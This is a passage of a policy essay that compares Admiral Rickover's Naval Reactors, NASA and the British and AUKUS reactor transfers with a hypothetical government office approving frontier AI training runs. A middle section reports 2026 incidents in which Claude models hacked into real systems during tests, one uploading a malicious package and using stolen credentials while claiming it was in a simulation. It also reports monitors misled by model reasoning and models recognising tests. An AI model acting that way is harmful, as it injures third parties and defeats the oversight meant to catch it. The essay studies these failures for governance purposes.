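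The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without losing another crew. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of such a run was about two in three, so the record is weak evidence that the reform worked.

### Which parts others could copy

| Attempt | Procedures and inspection | Power over design | Technical staff | Control of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport | Yes | Yes, over the reactor | Naval Reactors and Bettis | Government paid for most of the reactor |
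| Shaw's division | Yes | Government research only | Some from Naval Reactors | Research budget |
| Nuclear utilities' institute | Yes | No | Its own, plus staff from utilities | Some influence on insurance costs |
| Watkins | Yes | Formally | Too few | Yes |
| NASA | Partly | Requirements and waivers | Already had many engineers | Separate funds for technical authorities |

Procedures and inspection were the easiest parts to copy. An organization can write procedures down, and its managers can accept inspection without giving up the right to make decisions. Power over design has to come from someone who already has it, and that person will usually resist.

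Watkins had formal power and money but too few people to use them well. The utilities' institute had no power over design but seems to have done better. By 1980 the industry had settled on its reactor types, and many of the remaining problems were in operation and maintenance, where inspection and training can help. Shaw, by contrast, was trying to develop a new kind of reactor, and discipline could not make up for what his engineers didn't know.

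Rickover doubted that others would accept the discipline. He thought too many utility executives were lawyers or financiers who did not understand what the technology required. Even with people he had trained, the demands on him were tremendous, and Duncan reports that Rickover knew of no other way to achieve safety. In the 1979 article that Yang reprints, Rickover recalls that an officer about to run a large federal agency asked him for half an hour of advice, and he answered that the officer could not learn to be king in that time.

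He was probably too pessimistic about the utilities, which did become more disciplined. But they founded their institute only after Three Mile Island frightened every company with a reactor. Watkins and NASA also made their biggest changes after public failures.

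## Control over technology shared with Britain and Australia

Naval Reactors can reject a design at Bettis because the US government owns the laboratory and pays for the work, but it has no such leverage over a foreign navy. Britain bought an American submarine reactor in 1958, and Australia expects to get several in the 2030s. In both cases the United States had to decide how much control to keep and how much responsibility to accept in return.

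### A reactor for the *Dreadnought*

Britain first tried to design a nuclear submarine alone, because American law barred sharing reactor technology even with allies. Jones (2021), in *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion*, describes a gas-cooled design that kept growing. Highly enriched uranium was scarce, so the engineers planned to use fuel only about twice as rich in uranium-235 as natural uranium. That fuel required a core 18 feet across and a submarine of 5,000 tons instead of 2,500. The engineers believed the American core was six feet across. The Admiralty shelved the project in 1952. By 1955 a new team had settled on a pressurized-water reactor. It learned what it could from congressional reports and the reactor data that Rickover had released for industry.

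Rickover visited Britain in August 1956 and May 1957, and a British team toured the *Nautilus* prototype, Electric Boat and Knolls that June. The visits led to more and more questions, and in January 1958 Rickover suggested that Britain simply buy a plant, partly to free his staff from answering them.

He also wanted any exchange to go from government to government, not from one industrial site to another, and this became an obstacle to agreement. According to NR-HA's *UK Nuclear Submarine efforts 1946*, he finally asked Lord Mountbatten, the head of the Royal Navy, whether Britain wanted to satisfy its pride or build a nuclear submarine as quickly as possible. Mountbatten chose speed, and they settled the matter in five minutes.

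Rickover recommended the plant from the *Skate*, which was already proven. The Admiralty wanted the *Skipjack*'s plant, which was new but more than twice as powerful, and got it. Rickover would probably not have left such a choice to a contractor.

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958. Most of it concerns nuclear weapons and military information, but Article III covers the submarine. Under the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), the main terms were:

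- Britain could buy one complete propulsion plant, with spare parts, and replacement fuel for ten years.
- Britain would receive secret information on the plant's safety features, and whatever else it needed to design, make and run such a plant.
- The United States did not guarantee that any information was accurate or any equipment suitable. Britain had to cover all liability for accidents once the plant left the United States, even if the cause was a fault in the American design.
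- Neither country could pass the other's secrets or equipment to a third country without permission, unless that country already had the same information from the owner.

The governments set these limits, but companies carried out the sale. In January 1959 Rolls-Royce and two partners formed a company, Rolls-Royce and Associates, to deal with Westinghouse. According to Rolls-Royce's *celebrating 50 years*, the purchase included "full access to design philosophy", so British engineers could learn why the plant was designed as it was as well as how to run it.

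Britain bought Rickover's reactor but delegated to a company much of the authority that he kept for headquarters. Horlick, then the Royal Navy's chief engineer, reports in *Submarine Propulsion in the Royal Navy* (1982) that Rolls-Royce and Associates had acted since 1959 as the navy's delegated authority for reactor design and purchasing.

### Britain on its own

Once it had the American plant, Britain could have tried to buy more American reactors, but it chose to use what it had learned to develop its own, which proved difficult. It had planned to start a land prototype at Dounreay, in Scotland, in January 1960. In September 1963 small leaks appeared in the prototype's nickel-alloy pipes, and within weeks there were twelve. The engineers could not agree on the cause, so in early 1964 they decided to replace all the nickel-alloy piping, which had 1,658 welds. The reactor did not go critical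 until January 1965.

The *Dreadnought* joined the fleet in April 1963. Palmer's *Management of Key Technologies in the UK Naval Nuclear Propulsion Programme* dates the first all-British plant and core to HMS *Valiant* in 1966, although Jones describes that core as a development of the American one. By 2021 Britain had built 32 nuclear submarines, and only the *Dreadnought* had an American reactor.

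After the sale, the two navies did not cooperate on propulsion plants again until the mid-1990s, when they began exchanging senior officers. Rickover probably wanted this separation, since he had offered the plant to stop the flow of questions and expected the British to become good enough to improve on it themselves. But the separation lasted more than a decade after he retired, so it can't have depended on him alone.

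The arrangement suited Naval Reactors because it was not responsible for British designs, though it had no power to approve them. Britain had to repair the reactor leak that the *Tireless* developed in 2000, because the plant was British.

Jack Edwards, the scientist who led the early British work, regretted the purchase. He thought Britain could have built its own submarine about two years later, without becoming "so dependent on the whim of the U.S. Congress". Two years seems optimistic, since the *Valiant* arrived three years after the *Dreadnought* even with American help. But the purchase caused some of that delay, because the Admiralty had paused work on the British core in 1958 to learn from the American plant.

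Britain has since given up some of its independence. Its newest reactor, PWR3, contains elements of the Virginia-class design. An amendment to the 1958 agreement, which the UK Government published in 2014, extended the fuel clause to any propulsion plant the United States transfers and dropped the ten-year limit.

### Rickover and the NATO fleet

Rickover was much less willing to help other allies. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched its first satellites, the Eisenhower administration offered to help NATO members develop nuclear submarines without consulting Naval Reactors. Rickover told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the following February that the Soviet Union could still learn a great deal from American reactors, and that each additional country with the technology made a leak to Moscow more likely. Congress changed the law that summer but gave itself 60 days to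 block any agreement. Rickover's friends on the committee could therefore stop a deal he opposed.

The most ambitious proposal was the multilateral force, a fleet of submarines with Polaris nuclear missiles that several NATO countries would own and pay for together. Each submarine would have a crew from several countries, so that no single country could seize it. Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor advising the State Department, proposed it in 1960. It became urgent after December 1962, when President Kennedy agreed to sell Polaris missiles to Britain. By early 1963 Pentagon officials expected to start with three submarines, each with sailors from three countries.

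Rickover objected that differences in language and training would make accidents more likely. His bigger objection was that the Americans could not keep secrets on such a ship. He told the Navy's leaders that if they had to accept the plan, the captain and everyone operating the reactor should at least come from the same country.

Kennedy met Rickover for half an hour on February 11, 1963. Rickover had warned close colleagues that he might come back without a job. Duncan reports that Kennedy soon told the National Security Council that Rickover had persuaded him to prefer surface ships to submarines for the allied force. This may overstate Rickover's influence, because Kennedy already doubted that the allies really wanted the force or that Congress would approve submarines for it. John McCone, by then head of the CIA, argued that the danger and the opposition in Congress were exaggerated,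 but he did not change the decision.

The Navy tested a mixed-nationality crew on the steam-powered destroyer *Claude V. Ricketts* in 1964 and 1965. Half the crew were American and the rest came from five allied navies. The ship earned an excellent rating in the fleet's annual exercises, but in some tense moments sailors had to push foreign colleagues aside because they could not explain themselves quickly enough in English. This supports Rickover's point about safety but not his point about secrets, since Americans ran all the ship's codes and communications. The Navy never tried a mixed crew on a nuclear ship.

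Duncan covers only this part because much of the other diplomacy was still too sensitive to publish, so it is hard to know how often Rickover blocked help to a particular country, or how often he tried and failed.

### What Australia may have

On September 15, 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced a partnership called AUKUS. Its first project was to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines without nuclear weapons. Australia has no nuclear power stations and had never run a naval reactor, so it started with much less nuclear experience than Britain had in 1958.

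The three countries began by sharing information under an agreement they signed in November 2021, which took effect the following February. According to President Biden's message to Congress, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2024), the agreement covered only the information they needed to work out a plan. They announced the plan in March 2023. Australia would buy Virginia-class submarines from the United States, then build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, with Britain. SSN-AUKUS follows a British design with some American technology.

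An August 2024 agreement, in force since January 2025, allows Britain and the United States to sell Australia naval nuclear propulsion plants and their fuel. They may supply the fuel only inside complete, welded reactor units (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom*, 2024). Each unit contains highly enriched uranium. The units for SSN-AUKUS submarines will never need refueling, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*.

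Australia may not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess used fuel for its submarines, and it may fuel them only with uranium from its allies. Those allies may not give it information important to building or running an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Sealed reactor units make these bans easier to keep, because Australia never has to handle fresh fuel. To misuse the uranium, it would have to cut open a reactor and process the fuel in a plant it has promised not to have.

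Other terms resemble those of 1958. Australia is responsible for how it uses the technology, and it must cover its allies' liability for nuclear accidents, except those on an American submarine before the handover. It must also dispose of all the used fuel and radioactive waste. If Australia invents something using an ally's reactor secrets, that ally owns the invention and Australia keeps a free license for government use.

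One clause requires every computer system that handles the shared reactor information, in any of the three countries, to meet Naval Reactors' requirements. Naval Reactors did not get similar power over how Australia runs a submarine, but Australia has promised to uphold the American and British programs' standards.

### Sailors, a regulator and inspectors

In 1963 the US Navy's top admiral doubted that foreigners would ever be allowed to train on American prototype reactors, where engineers also did secret research. In July 2023 the first three Australian officers graduated from the US Navy's Nuclear Power School, then trained on a working reactor in South Carolina. Other Australians have trained with the Royal Navy. Training passes on habits that can't be written into a treaty, and it helps the Americans judge whether Australian crews are ready. Australia's first experts will also have learned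 about naval reactors entirely from the country's suppliers.

Naval Reactors regulates itself, but Australia created a separate naval nuclear safety regulator under a 2024 law. The regulator answers to the defense minister but is independent of the navy and of the agency buying the submarines. The AUKUS agreement allows the allies to share reactor information for regulation, but each country decides what to release. A regulator that can't see inside a sealed reactor unit will have to rely heavily on British and American safety analyses, at least at first.

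Australia must also satisfy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not make any. Article 14 of Australia's agreement with the agency lets it withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection for a military use such as propulsion, under a special arrangement. No country had made such an arrangement when AUKUS began. Australia opened talks in 2023, and must have the arrangement in place before either ally sends it any nuclear material.

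Before Australia can settle the terms with the agency, it must agree with Britain and the United States that the arrangement protects their secrets and does not unduly hamper the submarines. None of the three may show the inspectors secret reactor information. An inspector could in principle confirm that a welded unit was still closed without learning its design, but that would be harder while the submarine was away at sea for months.

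### AUKUS in late 2026

Australia has so far received personnel and commitments, but no reactors. Space War's *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year* reported in June 2026 that four American submarines would start rotating through a base near Perth in 2027, and that Australia would buy three second-hand submarines from 2032. The USS *Colorado* will be the first to join the rotation, according to Ceder's *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* (2026). The rotating submarines will stay under American command, so Naval Reactors will keep its normal authority over them.

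Engineers finished the preliminary design review for the new submarine class on July 1, three months early (Langford, 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*). Britain has confirmed that production will begin in 2027 (Thomas, 2026, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*). *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, 2026) describes the partnership as scaffolding that still has to prove it can bear weight. That is true of the controls on reactors and fuel, which nobody can test until Australia has both.

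### What control costs the partner

| Control | Britain after 1958 | Australia under AUKUS | Cost to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding design data | Full access to one plant, then little exchange until the mid-1990s | Each ally decides what to release; no enrichment or reprocessing secrets | Britain had to solve later problems itself; Australia can't easily check a design |
| Sealed units | None; Britain went on to make its own cores | All fuel arrives in welded reactors | Australia depends on its suppliers if a fault develops inside |
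| Training | Visits, then Britain's own courses from 1958 | American and British schools | Few independent experts in the early years |
| Conditions on stewardship | Liability, secrecy and no transfers to others | The same, plus waste, computer security and inspections | Long-term duties under rules that others helped to write |

Britain's independence caused delays and added expense. Australia is accepting dependence to get submarines sooner, though it might have had little choice, since building a reactor industry from nothing would take decades.

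The United States and Britain can demand their equipment back if Australia breaks its promises on nuclear weapons, but it is hard to imagine them removing a reactor from an unwilling ally's submarine. They could much more easily withhold spare parts and technical advice, without which a submarine would soon have to stay in port.

Australia has less protection if its allies change their minds. Any of the three countries can end the agreement with a year's notice, but Australia would still have to deal with the waste and the liability, and would still be banned from enrichment. Even before a sale, American law requires the president to certify that giving up the submarine will not weaken the US Navy's undersea forces. Edwards's complaint about Congress would apply more strongly to Australia.

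In all these cases, one government lent or sold its technology under set conditions, and no two governments shared authority over a reactor's design. The NATO fleet would have had joint owners and mixed crews, but its submarines would have been American. British and American officers now work in each other's propulsion offices, but each office answers to its own government. The AUKUS partners must settle disputes by consulting one another, and no joint director or outside judge can decide them. These cases offer no precedent for an international AI project in which several governments run one technical office.

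## AI contractors: could an office specify and check their work?

A single government would not have to share its technical office with allies, but the office would still need real control over what companies built. Suppose that the government paid frontier AI developers to work for a public project and set up an office like Naval Reactors to approve their designs. The argument that this would work has five premises:

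1. Government technical control caused much of Naval Reactors' good record.
2. That control depended on features that another office could reproduce.
3. An office can specify and check AI systems well enough for its control to mean something.
4. A government could gain the power and staff that the office would need.
5. The benefits would outweigh the lost speed and the concentration of power.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Naval history provides a good deal of evidence about whether control mattered and which parts of it others can copy, but much less about premise 3, because nobody doubted that engineers could measure a reactor.

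### Who has proposed what

The most direct proposal to copy Naval Reactors came from two serving naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, in War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* They complained that no single officer was responsible for getting AI into the Navy's combat systems. They wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to appoint one, with control over who joined the program and how it trained them. A memorandum with the Defense Department's then-new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would give the officer some authority from outside the Navy. This arrangement would be much weaker than Rickover's, because the Navy also belongs to the Defense Department and one secretary could overrule both the Navy and the center.

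McLemore and Jimenez mainly wanted the Navy to move faster, but they also wanted accountable military personnel, not companies, to oversee AI weapons. They recognized that a safety rule to shut down an AI system in a confused situation may prevent deaths from friendly fire but may be wrong in the middle of a fight. The *Thresher*'s steam valves posed much the same problem. But a weapon has a fairly definite job, so their proposal does not show that anyone could write a specification for a general-purpose model.

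Yang has worked as a machine-learning engineer and advised the Department of Energy on AI, but he applies Rickover's example to industrial policy in general. He argues that the government needs technical staff and strong leaders as well as laws and money. His argument supports the idea that a government could build such an office again, whatever its purpose.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes the proposal with the strongest powers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The paper argues that a centralized project would need certain protections, but not that the US government should take over AGI development. The main protection is a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project, granted by Congress. The company's or government's engineers would have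 to persuade a supermajority of the board at four points: before the main training run, after it, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Any technical worker could halt a run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

The board would have much the same power of refusal as Naval Reactors, but it would judge only technical safety, whereas the director of Naval Reactors also has to get the ship built. In this respect the board would be closer to the independent technical authority that NASA tried after *Columbia*.

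*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an online essay that its author describes as rough notes, looks for habits that AI companies could adopt from high-reliability organizations such as power plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals. It suggests that tracking failures and auditing current practice would probably transfer, and it recommends further study of Rickover's training programs. Its main objection to the comparison is that these organizations repeat roughly the same task and soon learn of their mistakes, while AI research gives much slower and less certain feedback. The essay suggests the design of new aircraft as a better comparison, which also fits Naval Reactors, because its headquarters mostly judged designs.

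In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object to any such comparison because AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, changes quickly, and divides experts about its risks. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

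### A start-up predicted to half an inch

The start-up of a new core at the Shippingport power station on August 26, 1977, is a good example of what checking meant at Naval Reactors. The core was an experimental breeder that used thorium and uranium-233. It had no ordinary control rods, because they would have absorbed neutrons the breeder needed. According to *Startup of the Shippingport Light Water Breeder Reactor (LWBR)*, operators controlled the core by moving part of the fuel, called the seed, relative to the rest.

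According to Duncan's history for the Department of Energy, the operators that night raised twelve seed assemblies together, lifting them for seven seconds and then waiting 23 seconds to check the instruments. Only named people could sign for each step, and only if they had themselves observed that it was complete. The fuel rods were more than ten feet long, and when the reactor went critical after about four hours, the seed was 0.55 inch above the height the physicists had calculated.

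The physicists could predict this because they had spent more than a decade on measurements. In such a breeder, each neutron that the uranium-233 absorbs has to produce more than two new ones, because one keeps the reaction going, another turns a thorium atom into new fuel, and some get lost. Slow neutrons produced about 2.3, which was enough. At intermediate speeds the figure seemed to be only 2.07, which left almost nothing for losses. Bettis and Knolls measured it again and got 2.13. Adding the extra neutrons from fast reactions in thorium brought the overall figure to 2.26, and breeding looked possible again.

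Other early estimates had been badly wrong. In the mid-1960s, during work on a core for California's planned power station, engineers found that the fuel swelled more and its metal tubes were weaker than they had expected, so the fuel pressed hard against the tubes. Duncan reports that the laboratories used what they learned to build a computer model of the stresses inside the fuel.

Reactor physicists had also missed simpler predictions. In May 1951 the physicist Walter Zinn tried to start the first breeder reactor, in Idaho, with 40 kilograms of enriched uranium in 179 fuel rods. The crew put in the last spare rod and nothing happened (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). Zinn had underestimated how much fuel he needed. But he knew which quantity he had got wrong, and the mistake kept the reactor from starting rather than making it impossible to stop.

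AI developers have much less to calculate from. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it gets better at predicting text or completing tasks, and its abilities emerge along the way instead of being designed one by one. Developers can use small training runs to forecast a large model's average error at predicting text, sometimes very accurately, but they cannot tell from that error whether the model will be able to break into a computer network, or whether it will try. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise even the developers, and that some risks could arise before training is finished.

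### What the checks missed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an unusually detailed account of a failed check. Four of its models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. An outside company had built the tests. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, and found that the model usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable.

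The two failures have different implications for a government office. The internet connection was an ordinary engineering fault. A naval-style checklist requiring someone to sign that they had tested the connection and found it closed would probably have caught it. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

The model's behavior was much harder to check. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of a problem this serious, and its investigators could not find a single cause in the training. They built a new test that imitated the incident, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. The results were useful, but the investigators could build the test only because they already knew what to look for.

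Automated monitors also had limits. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning made them look permissible. Without that reasoning, the system flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably.

A second problem is that models can often recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, collects Anthropic's own figures. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a significant choice. For three earlier models, the share was 32 to 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little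 or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a good result could mean that the model is safe or only that it behaves well in tests.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. It adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

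A model's belief that it is in a simulation also does little to excuse what it does there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an attack that the same model made on real people during one of AISI's own tests. In simulated versions, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

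AI models could behave differently when they are being tested. Reactors don't, but the people Naval Reactors inspects could also act differently for an auditor. An AI office would need its own resident inspectors, with permanent access to the models' everyday work as well as formal tests.

Any check also depends on the company taking part. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. A shipbuilder could not have bypassed Naval Reactors like this.

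### Reactor engineers also started without data

The best reply to these difficulties is that reactor engineers also knew very little when Naval Reactors began. According to the Naval Submarine League, only eight reactors were operating in 1946. Three made material for weapons and five were small research reactors, and knowledge about producing useful power was scattered through classified files. Nobody then could have written a sound specification for a submarine reactor. Rickover's engineers learned to write one by measuring materials, publishing handbooks and running prototypes.

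AI researchers can run experiments of this kind, and one at Anthropic shows how useful they are and how late they can come. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for giving up honestly. It left these tasks out of a second version's training because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its behavior, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

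After the incidents, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the typical score for explaining away inconvenient evidence fell from 6 to 2. The released model scored 4. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was probably a mistake. The experiment measured how a training choice affects a model's behavior. An office would need this kind of knowledge, but Anthropic got it only after releasing the model.

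AI testers have one advantage over Rickover, because a developer can test an exact copy of the model that people will use. Rickover's land prototype was a separate machine from the submarine's reactor, with its own welds and faults.

But the reply is weaker in two other ways. Measurements for naval reactors from the 1950s were still useful in the 1970s, whereas companies replace their AI models every few months. Anthropic's investigators found it hard to generalize from just four models, because the company had trained them months apart and by different methods. The Idaho prototype also imitated conditions at sea fairly well, but nobody can yet build an equally good imitation of everything a general-purpose model might encounter.

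### Byrnes's case on both sides

This difference between the test and the real world is central to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026), the most careful discussion of whether engineering discipline can transfer to AI. Steven Byrnes is a full-time AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, where his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine missiles and a sensor for a probe to the sun. He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI researchers to adopt other professions' safety practices. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages of specifications, listing the required behavior and acceptable error rates for each use.

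His colleagues knew exactly what each device had to do and under what conditions. They understood how it worked well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They then ran tests that produced measurements, not just a pass or fail, and compared the measurements with their predictions to find anything they had overlooked. The Shippingport start-up closely fits this description.

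Byrnes first argues that nobody could do this for AGI, because its most valuable use would be to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI system doing similar work would be valuable because it could handle tasks its makers had not imagined.

Byrnes then argues that the engineers' practices are still necessary, calling them "the bare minimum" for a task that has to succeed on the first try. The solar probe had to work the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, and the first AI systems with a real chance to take power from people would have to behave well the first time too. He says he does not know how to apply the practices to AI, but suspects that a specification would have to describe a system's motives instead of its actions.

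Byrnes argues that a list of things a system must not do, such as break the law, would not be an adequate specification, because a capable system would find loopholes in any list. He adds that if a system could reliably follow the spirit of the rules, one rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to build such a system. He also disputes the view that developers can correct mistakes as they go because models improve gradually. He compares this to testing whether a bomb will ignite the atmosphere by setting off slightly larger bombs each time.

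Some readers defended a more modest goal. One suggested making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, just as car makers build reliable cars without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes answered that a car can be almost perfectly reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Another reader pointed out that engineers can build a switch that cuts the power to a system's data center, even if they can't predict what the system will do.

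Byrnes is persuasive about systems that act freely in the world for years, but a government customer does not have to buy such systems. Rickover's office approved a reactor only for a particular ship. An AI office could likewise approve a model only for listed jobs on listed computers, and require a new application for anything else. The weakness of this approach is that if general-purpose systems have far more commercial or military value than limited ones, the people paying for the project will want to remove the limits.

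### An illustration: approving one training run

Suppose a contractor wants to train a model that would do scientific research on government computers with no internet connection. Training would use four times the effective computing power of the company's last model, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as raw computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Anthropic's rules in 2025 required new tests after an increase of that size. This case is invented, but the steps are the ones Naval Reactors used for a change to a reactor.

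The company would first write a recommendation that included any objections from its staff, with a safety case as the main attachment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case must state its objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

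A headquarters engineer would then send the recommendation to colleagues, who would each have to agree to the reply:

| Who signs | Evidence needed | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Company's project manager | Training plan, predicted results, staff objections | Forecasts of specific abilities and habits |
| Engineer for capabilities | Results on dangerous tasks, such as hacking | Agreed limits, and tests hard enough to show the worst the model could do |
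| Engineer for training | Review of practice tasks for any that reward cheating | A clear link between faults in training and later behavior |
| Engineer for behavior | Records of long, realistic tasks | Tests that models do not recognize as tests |
| Engineer for isolation | A live check that no route to the internet exists | Little, apart from confidence that a skilled model could not find a new route |
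| Engineer for monitoring | Trials in which monitors stop harmful actions | Monitors that a model's reasoning cannot mislead |
| Project officer | Cost and delay of stopping at each stage | Little |

The engineer responsible for isolation could sign much as a naval engineer would, but the engineer responsible for behavior could not, at least if signing meant vouching that the model would behave well in its new job.

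The safety case would also need a target. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative one of less than a one in 10 million chance per year that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. Operating experience alone could not prove that a system meets this target. By the calculation that applies to the naval accident record, 95 percent confidence would require 30 million years of operation without such an event. Running many copies at once would not help much, because identical copies share the same flaws.

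The company would therefore have to argue from what it knew about the model. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases to argue that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. After the incidents of 2026, a company could hardly argue that about hacking. It would have to show either that its safeguards work or that the model would not use its abilities to do harm. Both arguments depend on the items missing from the table.

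If the signatories disagreed, the director would hear both sides and could ask for more analysis. This step might have made a difference to Mythos 5. An engineer who objected to dropping the impossible tasks would have had little evidence at the time, but the director could have delayed the release until someone ran the comparison that Anthropic ran later. The director could also have trusted the early signs of laziness and approved the release, as the company did.

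The office would probably attach conditions to an approval. It could let training begin on isolated computers and require the company to predict in writing what the model would be able to do at each stage. If the results fell outside the predicted range, the company would have to stop training until someone could explain why. The first predictions would be poor, as Zinn's was, but the office could tell from the record of errors whether they were improving. This would be one of the easiest naval practices to copy, because it could be done without first solving the problem of AI behavior.

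Premise 3 is therefore partly true. An office could already specify and check how much computing power a company used, where a model ran, what it could access, and who had reviewed the training. These controls would probably have prevented the incidents that Anthropic reported. But the office could not yet approve a very capable model's behavior the way headquarters approved a reactor, because its engineers could not predict that behavior from the design or rely on tests to reveal it.

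An honest office would then have to refuse many requests. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this, reasoning that pauses are likely to be necessary if the project insists on a convincing safety case and nobody can produce one for very advanced models in time. Rickover could reject the *Seawolf*'s sodium-cooled reactor because he had a water-cooled one that worked. An AI office would have a similar alternative only if the government were willing to keep using older, less capable models while engineers worked on the safety case for newer ones.

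## AI contractors: could a government gain the power and staff?

An office that refuses many requests needs the power to make its contractors accept the refusals. Premise 4 is that a government could gain that power over AI contractors, and enough good engineers to use it. Naval Reactors has both. It is the sole buyer of the Navy's reactors, so a company that falls out with it can't sell the design to anyone else. The government also owns the laboratories, sites and fuel.

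Frontier AI developers can refuse government demands much more easily than Naval Reactors' contractors can, because more than a billion people use AI and the companies own or rent the computers that train it.

### A very small customer

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). In July 2025 it had won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agreement would average at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

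Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about $2.6 billion, a thirteenth of its revenue in the same months of 2026. At $25 million a quarter, the agreement would have brought in $75 million in that period, or about 3 percent of revenue. The government therefore lost most of its importance as a customer in little more than a year, without buying any less. Sales to other agencies would raise its current share, but even ten times as much business would be only 1.5 percent of revenue.

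A government could become a bigger customer, but that would be expensive. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure. The $70 billion due within 12 months is about 29 times the Energy Department's fiscal 2027 request for Naval Reactors. A public project would need less, since much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers.

Buying shares might not give a government control either. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, Anthropic proposed to raise roughly $60 billion from the public. But a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and a company set up by the founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

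### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government tested its power over one AI developer, Anthropic, in 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

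On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

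Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The formal designation came in early March. Even then, an under secretary wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

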